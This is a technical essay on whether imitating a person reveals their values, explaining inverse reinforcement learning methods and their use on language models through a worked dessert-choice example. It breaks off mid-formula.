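# Does imitating a person reveal their values? Human mimicry and inverse reinforcement learning

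## What it means to copy a person's behaviour and to infer what they want

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers what the agent is trying to achieve. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a numerical measure of success and a program searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Imitation learning is simpler than both, because the program learns to do what a demonstrator does without inferring why. Large language models begin as imitators in this sense, since developers first train them to continue text that people wrote. This gives practical importance to the older question of whether a program that predicts a person well has thereby learned what the person values, or at least done most of the work needed to learn it.

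A program can predict a person's choices without identifying what she wants. For example, Ada chooses between cake and fruit every evening. Over 100 evenings she takes cake 80 times and fruit 20 times, in no discernible pattern. A program that assigns cake a probability of 80 per cent each evening predicts her choices as well as possible. Ada may prefer cake but sometimes choose carelessly. She may want to eat fruit every night but give in to cake four evenings out of five. Or she may like both and want this mix. All three explanations fit the same record, and the program's predictions are equally good under each.

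### States, rewards and two meanings of "value"

Researchers describe such cases as Markov decision processes. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is something the agent can do there, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. ("Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next.) *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines a *policy* as a mapping from every state to a probability for each action. In the state "evening, cake and fruit on the table", Ada's policy gives cake a probability of 0.8 and fruit 0.2. Her whole policy also covers what she would do at a wedding, with a toothache, or if cake tripled in price, and nobody will ever observe most of it. A *mimic* is a model that reproduces such a policy, for one person or for a population.

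A *reward function* R attaches a number to each state and action, and the number measures how good that action in that state is for the agent. Since actions have later consequences, what the agent tries to maximise is a sum over time, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each step's reward relative to the one before:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Two more quantities follow from this sum. V(s) is the total the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to a given policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and keeps to the policy afterwards:

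Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh tells robotics students that a perfect planner takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Eating cake tonight gives Ada a reward of 10 and eating fruit gives her 6, but cake also leaves her sluggish, which takes 5 off tomorrow evening's reward whatever she eats then. Compared with fruit, cake gives her 4 more tonight and a discounted loss of 5γ tomorrow. If γ is 0.9, that loss is 4.5, so fruit has the higher Q. If γ is 0.5, the loss is only 2.5, so cake's Q is higher by 1.5. Lowering γ, the weight on tomorrow, reverses her choice even though the reward function stays the same.

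V and Q are called *value functions*, but they are different from a person's values. V depends on the policy, the discount and the surroundings as well as the reward. If Ada moved to a town without a bakery, the V of her evenings might well fall, even though she still cared about exactly the same things. A chess program that accurately estimates the chance of winning from any position has an excellent value function, but its programmers supplied the goal of winning. Its success is not evidence that anyone can find a goal that nobody has supplied.

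Values in the ordinary sense are closer to the reward function, if they correspond to anything in this scheme, but even that is an assumption. The "reward hypothesis" in reinforcement learning holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the dogmas that the field should re-examine. Abbeel and Ng raise a practical difficulty in a footnote about driving. They write that the "true" reward a driver maximises is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to put in English but very hard to express as a function of the states of the road.

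### Copying the behaviour

The plainest way to build a mimic is *behavioural cloning*. One collects pairs of situation and action from the demonstrator and trains a model, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the action from the situation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the objective as a search for the policy π with the highest average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. For Ada one can do the sum by hand. If the mimic gives cake a probability p, the log-likelihood of her 100 evenings is

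80 log p + 20 log (1 − p)

which is highest where 80/p = 20/(1 − p), that is, at p = 0.8. No term in the formula stands for what Ada likes, and a mimic can reach the best possible score without one. Whether a large model comes to represent her likes anyway, as a help in predicting her, is a separate matter and a contested one.

Language models learn in the same way. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends the token to the text. After "The color of the sky", to use Sun and van der Schaar's example, the policy picks "is" and then "blue". Training raises the probability of whatever token the human writer chose. Sun and van der Schaar class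 both pre-training on a large body of text and later fine-tuning on example answers as behavioural cloning. They point out that this decision process has every component except a reward, such as winning a game.

A freshly pre-trained language model mimics a population, everyone who wrote its training text. A finished chat assistant differs because developers usually also train it on people's preferences between answers.

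A mimic that accurately reproduces recorded behaviour can still go wrong when it acts on its own. Sun and van der Schaar reproduce a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues on how its mistakes accumulate. If a mimic errs at a rate ε in the states the demonstrator visits, the best general guarantee on its number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε rather than Tε. With an error rate of one in 100 and a run of 100 steps, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1. Mistakes can compound because one may take the mimic into a state the demonstrator never entered, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. A self-driving car that drifts a little, for example, may then drift further. Rohatgi and colleagues find that if the model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's policy, enough data makes long outputs as faithful as short ones. Otherwise, the error of ordinary next-token training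 can grow with output length.

"Predicts Ada well" can mean predicting what she does on evenings like the recorded ones, or in every situation she could ever meet. Arguments about perfect mimics rely on the second meaning, and 100 evenings of dessert are far too little data for that.

### Why anyone wants the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They proposed using it to acquire a skill from a demonstrator and to find out what a natural system is optimising. A machine could also acquire a skill by copying the behaviour directly. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list three cases where it helps to infer the reward instead: when the machine must outperform people, when it must work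 in new environments, and when someone needs to understand what it is doing.

Outperforming the demonstrator matters most for the dispute about values. Suppose Ada wants fruit but gives in to cake. An assistant that shops by copying her brings home cake on 80 days out of 100, repeating a habit she regrets. To serve her better, it needs some way to tell which of her choices were lapses. This problem does not arise in Go, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on the games of human experts, and further training towards winning could then carry it past them. Nobody has an agreed score like that for a person's life. In an essay on inferring goals, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that a more accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther"; anything beyond that has to come from an explicit model of the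 person's mistakes.

Abbeel and Ng built a test world that shows why knowing the reward helps in a new environment. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 regions and put rewards on a few of them. A policy for this world needs an entry for each of the 16,384 squares, while the reward is only 64 numbers, most of them zero. One of their comparison programs repeated the expert's move on any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random on all the others. Modern mimics generalise much better, so the comparison makes inverse reinforcement learning look stronger than it would against imitation today. But if somebody puts a wall across the grid, an agent following the old policy walks into it, while anyone who has the 64 numbers can compute a new route. Likewise, the 80 per cent forecast is no help when there is a pear tart on Ada's table, but a reward that weighs sweetness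 against health would be. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they present this as the assumption their field is based on and don't claim to have proved it.

Inspection is currently the weakest of these reasons. When a reward consists of weights on a few named features, such as collisions and keeping to the middle lane, an engineer can read it and object to it. But the reward models that developers use with language models are themselves neural networks, and are hardly easier to read than the policy. They still have a practical use that a policy alone lacks, as Sun and van der Schaar stress, because a developer can use them to score several of the language model's answers and discard the poor ones.

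### The planner between wants and actions

All of these uses require the right reward, but an observer sees only a person's actions. Mindermann and Armstrong call whatever turns the person's wants into actions a *planner*. Formally, it is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A pair of planner and reward (p, R) is a *decomposition* of a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those wants and that way of deciding would behave exactly as π describes.

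One decomposition of Ada's policy treats her as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Her odds of choosing cake over fruit are 80 to 20, or 4, so the reward for cake must exceed the reward for fruit by log 4, about 1.39. In another decomposition, the reward is higher for fruit, but each evening the planner has an 80% chance of grabbing the sweetest thing in sight and otherwise follows her considered preference. This also gives 80% cake and 20% fruit. Both decompositions give the same forecasts for these evenings, but they have different implications for which dessert Ada would thank a friend for bringing.

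Standard training offers no obvious way to choose between them. Machine learning is good at predicting observable signals accurately but less useful for unobservable variables, a point that Steinhardt and Evans apply to inverse reinforcement learning. We can observe Ada's choices but not her reward or her planner.

Better data, even enough to imitate a person perfectly, would not obviously settle the central disagreement. Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer's task is to produce any reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it far from solved. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly assume an observer who already knows the person's policy perfectly and can learn nothing more by watching.

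### Where the positions part

Some think a good imitation of a person comes close to containing their values, because anyone who has the policy can run inverse reinforcement learning on it to obtain the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong disagree, because very different rewards can fit the same policy if each is paired with a suitable planner. Others accept their argument but hope to infer the values by adding assumptions about people, like those people seem to make about one another. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* reports that participants who learned by watching others appeared to track what was valuable to the people they watched, which simple copying would not require. Some researchers would skip the inference and build systems that act as a thoughtful person would, without writing down a reward function. Others doubt that a person has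 a single value function to recover, in which case there is no correct way to split their behaviour into a reward and a planner.

Much of this depends on three questions. The first is whether a complete policy determines one reward function or only a family of them when the observer already knows the person's planner. The second is whether a program can learn a person's biases and rewards together from behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the biases in advance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that this was worth trying because existing techniques assumed that people act optimally, which is plainly false, and writing out every human bias by hand did not look promising either. The third is how far anyone should trust the rewards that researchers extract from current models, which copy people only in part.

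## How inverse reinforcement learning works

Every method of inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, which requires an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The methods differ mostly in that assumption. Ada's 100 evenings illustrate this, since the methods give different results for the same 80 cakes and 20 fruits. Suppose, for simplicity, that tonight's dessert has no effect on tomorrow. The only unknown is then the gap between her reward for cake and her reward for fruit.

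### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The oldest method assumes a demonstrator who never makes a mistake. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell work out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces their condition. Here R is a list of rewards, one for each state, P₁ holds the transition probabilities for the demonstrator's action, and Pₐ holds those for some other action a:

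(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value function V of the demonstrator's policy, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. P₁V is the average V of the next state after the demonstrator's action, and PₐV is the average after the alternative. So the condition holds when, in every state, the average V of the next state is at least as high after the demonstrator's action as after any other action.

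A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every V is then zero and all behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrator's. So does any other reward that is equal in all states. A reward that meets the condition still meets it after being multiplied by a positive number, or after potential shaping, which adds discounted differences of a function of the state. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. It affects all three of their algorithms, two of which are for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who has only recorded runs.

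To choose among the sets of rewards that pass, they favour the one under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin. They also cap the size of the rewards, because otherwise scaling up the rewards would widen the margin without limit. An adjustable penalty on the total size of the rewards pushes most of them to zero and keeps the answer simple.

Suppose Ada had taken cake on all 100 evenings. Her choices would then be optimal as long as her reward for cake was at least as high as her reward for fruit. With a cap of 1, the margin rule sets cake at +1 and fruit at −1, a gap of 2. If an engineer raises the cap to 10, the gap becomes 20, although Ada's choices are the same. If the penalty exceeds 1 per unit of reward, it outweighs the gain in margin, and the best answer is again zero for both desserts. The engineer's settings therefore determine how strong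 a preference the method reports, and whether it reports one at all, even though Ada's behaviour determines which dessert can rank higher.

This method handles Ada's real record worse. It assumes she is a perfect planner, who would take cake on some evenings and fruit on others in the same situation only if she found them equally good. It therefore sets the gap between their values to exactly 0 and treats her four-to-one habit as indifference. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

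### Earning what the demonstrator earns

Abbeel and Ng ask less of the demonstrator, who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". They ask more of the reward, which has to be a weighted sum of features that the engineer lists in advance. In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is w · φ(s), meaning each feature times its weight, added up. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

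μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The expected total reward of the policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected total whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart, their expected totals also differ by at most ε, provided the weight vector has length at most 1. A program can therefore match the demonstrator's expected total without learning the demonstrator's weights.

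The algorithm gets there in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, an engineer can inspect the collection and pick an acceptable policy, or mix several policies at random in proportions that reproduce the demonstrator's totals. The numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed in Abbeel and Ng's proofs grow a little faster than the number of features and do not depend on the number of states. If the features leave out something that the true reward includes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omission.

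Ada's case needs only one feature, with a value of 1 for cake and 0 for fruit. Her feature expectation is 0.8. The loop starts with a policy that tosses a coin, which has a feature expectation of 0.5. The weight that best separates Ada from the coin is +1, since she eats more cake than it does. The best policy for that weight is to eat cake every night, which has a feature expectation of 1. Ada's 0.8 now lies between 0.5 and 1, so no weight makes her better than both policies. The search returns a weight of 0, where the margin is 0, and the loop stops. Following the cake-only policy on 60 per cent of evenings and the coin on the other 40 per cent gives 80 per cent cake. This mixture does exactly as well as Ada whether she loves cake or wishes she could give it up. That guarantee does not depend on either of the loop's two guesses at her reward, +1 and 0.

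Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the underlying reward. In their driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program learned to drive in a recognisably similar way each time. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. But in another style, the driver kept off the road on the right and came back only to hit cars in the right lane. He spent 71 per cent of the time off the road and 29 per cent in the right lane, yet the weight for the right lane (0.059) was slightly higher than the weight for being off the road (0.056). The learned policy also depended on weights for the distance to the nearest car, so these two weights are compatible with how the program drove, but reading them as the driver's preferences would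 wrongly suggest that he preferred the right lane.

Paul Christiano makes the connection with mimicry explicit in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He calls the demonstrator Hugh, the part of the loop that chooses the weights Eva, and the part that finds the policies Arthur. In every round, Eva looks for a rule that distinguishes Hugh's behaviour from everything Arthur has tried, and Arthur then looks for behaviour that the rule classifies as Hugh's. Christiano thinks it is fair to call Eva's rule a reward function, but he prefers "classifier". In his view, the procedure directly imitates Hugh. It can never outperform him and will copy every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can measure.

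The claim about performance is right for a policy that matches the demonstrator exactly, because equal feature expectations mean equal total reward. Abbeel and Ng allow for a result "comparable to or better than" the expert's, and an engineer who inspects the collection might find a better policy in it. But the method isn't guaranteed to produce one, and the loop can't identify it if it does.

Christiano also describes a case where the rule goes wrong. In a video game, the human player sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A program trained on this rule can chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Eva uses the star because it distinguishes the human from the program, no matter how little the human cares about it. Christiano suggests that the human look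 at the rule, stop collecting stars and let Eva try again.

### Treating departures from the best choice as noise

Matching features can leave the behaviour itself open, since many different mixtures of policies have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by a principle from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over whole paths that match the demonstrator's features, they take the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads its probability most evenly and so adds no preference that the features don't require. In a world where actions have certain results, that distribution has a simple form:

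P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f is the list of feature totals along the path, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. For a single choice like Ada's, this model is the Boltzmann-rational planner.

To fit the weights, one looks for the θ that gives the observed paths the highest probability. The slope of the log-likelihood, or gradient, shows which way to move:

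gradient = the demonstrator's average features − the features the model expects

If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model predicts, that feature's weight should go up. Fitting ends when the predicted amounts match the demonstrator's. Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted amounts by working backwards from the possible end points and then forwards from the start, so they don't have to list every path.

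Ada's single weight θ is the reward gap between cake and fruit, and the model gives cake a probability of exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). With a gap of 0 this is 50 per cent. She actually takes cake 80 per cent of the time, so the gradient, averaged over evenings, is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Moving θ by one times the gradient raises the prediction to about 57 per cent, and further steps bring it closer to her record:

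| Steps taken | Reward gap θ | Predicted cake | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 67% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 77% | 0.03 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 80% | 0 |

The fit converges when exp(θ) = 4, so θ = ln 4, or about 1.39. It reaches the same value from any other starting point because the likelihood has a single peak.

Ada's evenings show only that her odds of choosing cake over fruit are 4 to 1. Converting those odds into a reward gap of 1.39 requires assuming that she follows the Boltzmann-rational rule. If she responded twice as strongly to differences in reward, so that the rule used exp(2R), the same evenings would give a gap of 0.69. Under the assumption of perfect planning, they gave a gap of 0. More evenings in the same proportion would make each estimate more precise but would not show which one is right.

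Fitting a reward also does not improve on the mimic's forecast. Behavioural cloning maximises the same likelihood and reaches the same 80 per cent, and the reward gap here is only the logarithm of the mimic's odds. A reward becomes useful when the same features appear in many situations, so that a few weights must explain many choices.

Ziebart and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on taxi routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. After dropping about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the features' weights to a fifth of the remainder and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. On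 average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the one the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and a margin-based method of choosing rewards gave 75.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that a few weights can carry over to journeys outside the training data, but much weaker evidence about what drivers want. Ziebart and colleagues scored the rewards by how well they predicted routes, and drivers who take a slow road out of habit are also predictable.

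How one models the noise also affects the reward one infers. Bayesian methods often use a rule in which the demonstrator chooses one action at a time:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the total reward if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Ziebart and colleagues compare the action-by-action rule, which uses these values, with their own model. In their example, a driver has three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. Under the action-by-action rule, the driver first chooses between two roads with equal odds, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the two that share a road get 25 per cent each.

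Suppose we infer rewards from the behaviour of real drivers, who use the three routes equally often. Under the maximum-entropy model, the routes have equal rewards. Under the action-by-action rule, two thirds of the drivers take the shared road because each route along it has a reward higher than the third route's by ln 2, or about 0.69. Both models allow for errors and fit the traffic perfectly, but only the action-by-action rule implies that drivers prefer the routes along the shared road.

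Ziebart and colleagues' formula is only an approximation when actions have uncertain results. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles these cases by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is an introduction to it.

### Keeping several rewards in play

The methods so far end with one set of weights, which hides how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every candidate reward. They begin with a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before anyone has looked at the behaviour. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if that reward were the true one, and it comes from the action-by-action rule above. Multiplying them gives the *posterior*, up to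 a constant:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Suppose Ada's sister considers only two possibilities, a gap of 1.39 in favour of cake and a gap of 1.39 in favour of fruit. She has heard Ada talk about her diet, so at first she thinks the fruit hypothesis is nine times as likely as the cake hypothesis. Each cake evening multiplies the odds of the cake hypothesis by 4, and each fruit evening divides them by 4. After four cakes and one fruit, the odds have grown by a factor of 4³ = 64, so she should give the cake hypothesis odds of 64 to 9, a probability of about 88 per cent. After the full 100 evenings, the factor is 4⁶⁰, or more than 10³⁶, and her prior makes practically no difference.

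Yet the sister may have been right. If Ada wants fruit but gives in to cake most nights, we would expect to see these same evenings. The posterior rules this out because the likelihood models every departure from the best choice as random noise, and so makes it less likely than the best choice. Even a confident prior about rewards can't make up for a wrong assumption about the planner. To allow for her hypothesis, the sister would have to consider a planner that yields to temptation and assign it a probability.

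The prior has a lasting effect only when different rewards predict the same behaviour. For example, rewards of 1.39 for cake and 0 for fruit predict the same choices as rewards of 11.39 and 10, so observing more choices doesn't change the relative odds of the two pairs of rewards from those in the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir meant the method both for learning a person's preferences for their own sake and for teaching a machine by demonstration. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses the posterior to construct a policy for an apprentice. If the goal is the highest expected total, the apprentice can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and plan for the average. After five evenings, the sister's average gap is about 1.04 in favour of cake, so she should bring cake, though there is a 12 per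 cent chance that Ada would rather have had fruit. A single fitted reward would not have given her that probability. The drawback is the computation required, since the basic method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward it tries.

### Matching behaviour without keeping a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, turned Christiano's picture of a classifier and an imitator into a practical method. It trains two models against each other, a *discriminator* and a mimic. The discriminator estimates whether each example of behaviour came from the demonstrator or the mimic. The mimic learns by reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The discriminator is usually a neural network, which can detect much subtler differences than Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums can.

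This calls for almost no assumption about how well the demonstrator plans, because the mimic is to reproduce the mistakes along with everything else. The reward that guides it is correspondingly odd. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, write down what an ideal discriminator would compute and derive from it the reward for a piece of behaviour:

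reward = log (its probability under the demonstrator / its probability under the mimic)

When a mimic of Ada picks cake half the time, the reward for cake is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the reward for fruit is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The difference is again 1.39, because the mimic has no preference to subtract. When the mimic picks cake 70 per cent of the time, the rewards are 0.13 and −0.41. At 90 per cent, they are −0.12 and 0.69, so fruit now has the higher reward. At 80 per cent, the mimic matches Ada, both rewards are 0 and the discriminator can only guess. Because the reward only corrects the mimic's current behaviour, an engineer could not use the final discriminator to find out what Ada likes.

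The advantage over behavioural cloning is that the mimic trains on the consequences of its own actions. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) show in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this family match the states the demonstrator visits as well as the actions taken there. A mimic that drifts into unfamiliar situations gets a low reward, whereas cloning never tests it outside the recorded ones. The drawback is that two competing models are hard to train.

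### Uses on language models

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to the stage of training in which a language model learns from example answers. They compared ordinary next-token training with adversarial imitation and with a form of inverse soft Q-learning, which learns a reward and a policy together from recorded text. They report small gains in quality over next-token training, and larger gains in the variety of answers, on school mathematics problems and news summaries. Adversarial training was stable on one family of models only when it started from a model already trained by ordinary imitation, and they found it very hard to stabilise on another family.

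Sun and van der Schaar want a reward model that doesn't need human comparisons between answers, which are noisy and expensive to collect. They train a discriminator on demonstrations and use its output as the score. The obvious version contrasts expert answers with the model's own, but it has the same problem as Christiano's star: the score can reward differences unrelated to quality. These differences arise because the expert answers may come from people or from a stronger model. To address this, they change which answers serve as good and bad examples.

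## The case that a good mimic nearly contains the person's values

All of these methods start from recorded behaviour, which is usually scarce. A good mimic of Ada would solve this problem, because a program could query it about any situation as often as needed and run inverse reinforcement learning on the answers. On this view, the hard part of learning someone's values is learning to predict them, and developers of language models are already doing that for people in general. The remaining step is to convert the policy into a reward, which takes a few lines of algebra under one common assumption.

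### Who has argued for it

On AXRP, Rohin Shah described the reasoning that once drew him to the subject. A superintelligent system would behave as an expected utility maximiser, so the main thing left to decide was its utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. Inverse reinforcement learning looked like the natural way to supply the right one. By 2020 he no longer agreed with this reasoning. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the project in its title as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. People are unlikely to write a good utility function by hand, because small errors can have bad results, but machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when it has suitable data.

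A version of the argument on the forum LessWrong doesn't even require the brain to store a reward function. It needs only a neural network that approximates human behaviour closely enough and a reward function that explains the network's choices. Observing more people should bring the estimated reward function closer to what humanity wants.

Jacob Cannell defended a more careful version around 2015, in the comments under a LessWrong post by Kaj Sotala. The post gives a good reason to expect a predictor to learn more than surface behaviour. Researchers had trained programs on tasks such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and the programs came to represent each word as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". A program needs something like a representation of gender to reject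 "the king sat on her throne", though nobody had asked for one. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts Ada across enough situations may need something like a representation of her tastes.

I am cautious about how far the analogy goes. The researchers could recognise gender in the numbers because they already knew which pairs of words differ in gender.

 Nobody has a list of Ada's true wants to compare with the inside of a model.

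Cannell proposed fitting a large model to human behaviour and reserving one component of it for the utility function. Whatever function best explained people's actions, as part of the whole model, would count as what they want. An engineer could then extract that component and combine it with a better model of the world and a longer planning horizon. Christiano asked him about his own easy goal inference problem, which assumes a complete table of what a person would do. Cannell thought it "pretty tractable" given unlimited computing power. He estimated that plain prediction would take a line or two of code, and extracting the utility function perhaps a few hundred. He expected the result to depend almost entirely on the data, because a near-infinite, perfect training set would overwhelm the programmer's initial assumptions.

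Christiano replied that if the data overwhelm the assumptions, they also overwhelm the assumption that the reserved component holds the person's values. The fitting procedure selects for accurate prediction, and a model can predict perfectly with something useless in the component marked "utility function". Cannell wrote out the standard equations for a planning agent and agreed. In those equations, the value of an action depends on the probability of each next state multiplied by the reward and future value of that state. A fit could therefore set every reward to 1 and encode the person's preferences in the probabilities. He proposed training the world model first, partly on scenes in which nobody acts, so that it would have less chance to absorb preferences. He came to think that fully carrying out the approach seemed to require reverse-engineering the brain.

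Cannell and Christiano came closest to agreeing about Atari games. Cannell suggested giving a program recordings of expert play without the score. A program that imitated the expert would only match the expert's play, including the errors, while one that inferred the score could go on to beat the expert. Christiano agreed that inferring the score could probably outperform imitation, but only if the program strongly favored simple rewards and gave the recordings less weight. "Get more points" is a far simpler explanation of the play than a reward that accounts for every fumble, so such a program would classify the fumbles as mistakes. The proposal is most convincing in cases like this, where a simple goal exists and the player mostly pursues it.

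### From choice probabilities to a reward

The technical argument assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. A *temperature* α measures how random the choices are: at a low α the person nearly always takes the best action, and at a high α the choices are close to even. The probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

where the sum runs over every action b available in that state. Let V(s) stand for α times the logarithm of that sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

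Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s)

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward for the action itself:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

The V in these formulas is a "soft" value, a little higher than the expected total reward because it includes a bonus for keeping choices random. When α is 1, a state with two options worth 0 each has a soft value of log 2, or about 0.69.

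Suppose Ada goes away for two evenings, α is 1, γ is 0.9, and fruit always has a reward of 0. On the second evening she takes cake 80 per cent of the time if she had fruit the night before, and 50 per cent if she had cake. The reward for cake that evening is then log 4 = 1.39 after fruit and 0 after cake, and the soft values of those two states are log 5 and log 2.

On the first evening she takes cake 80 per cent of the time, so its Q is 1.39 higher than fruit's. But eating cake lowers the value of the next evening by 0.9 × (log 5 − log 2) = 0.82 after discounting, so the first cake must have a reward of 1.39 + 0.82 = 2.21. Someone who looked only at the first evening would have missed the extra 0.82.

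*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) describes a closely related calculation that also works backwards from the final states. The paper claims that this recovers the true reward in closed form if the behaviour follows a Boltzmann distribution over optimal values. The example needed one more convention, the reward of 0 for fruit, because choice probabilities fix only the differences in value between actions in the same state and leave V undetermined.

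Many problems are too large for this kind of bookkeeping. Older methods handle them with one search inside another, as in Abbeel and Ng's loop. Garg and colleagues removed the nesting in *IQ-Learn* (2021) with a method called *inverse soft Q-learning*. They prove that, for a fixed policy, Q-functions and reward functions match one to one. Subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state from a Q-function gives its reward function. A program can therefore search over Q-functions alone. Each candidate gives a policy through the Boltzmann formula and a reward through the subtraction, so the program learns both in the same search.

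Q-functions and rewards match one-to-one, but it doesn't follow that policies and rewards do, since raising the values of both of Ada's options by the same amount leaves her choices unchanged. A one-to-one match between policies and rewards would nearly settle the dispute in the proposal's favour. Inverse soft Q-learning reaches a single answer by adding a term called a regulariser to the objective. In *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024), this term penalises large rewards, much like Ng and Russell's penalty twenty years earlier.

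### The reward in a language model's scores

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much bolder claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, which a developer can extract without further training.

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The Boltzmann formula turns these logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues treat the logits as Q-values. On recorded text, inverse soft Q-learning reduces to finding the Q-function that makes the recorded tokens most probable. Next-token training has the same objective, so the logits are already a solution. To get the reward for a token, a developer takes its logit and subtracts the soft value of the text with that token appended. Li and colleagues call this the *endogenous reward*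 because it comes from within the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for the later stage when developers fine-tune a model on example answers.

This is a mathematical link between imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, but the reward, like Ada's gap of 1.39, adds no information about the writers beyond the mimic's probabilities.

The formula becomes simpler for a whole response. Suppose a model continues "For dessert I'll have" with "some" half the time, and then with "cake" 80 per cent of the time or "fruit" 20 per cent. With α at 1 and no discounting, the rewards for "some cake" are

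log 0.5 + V(prompt) − V(after "some")

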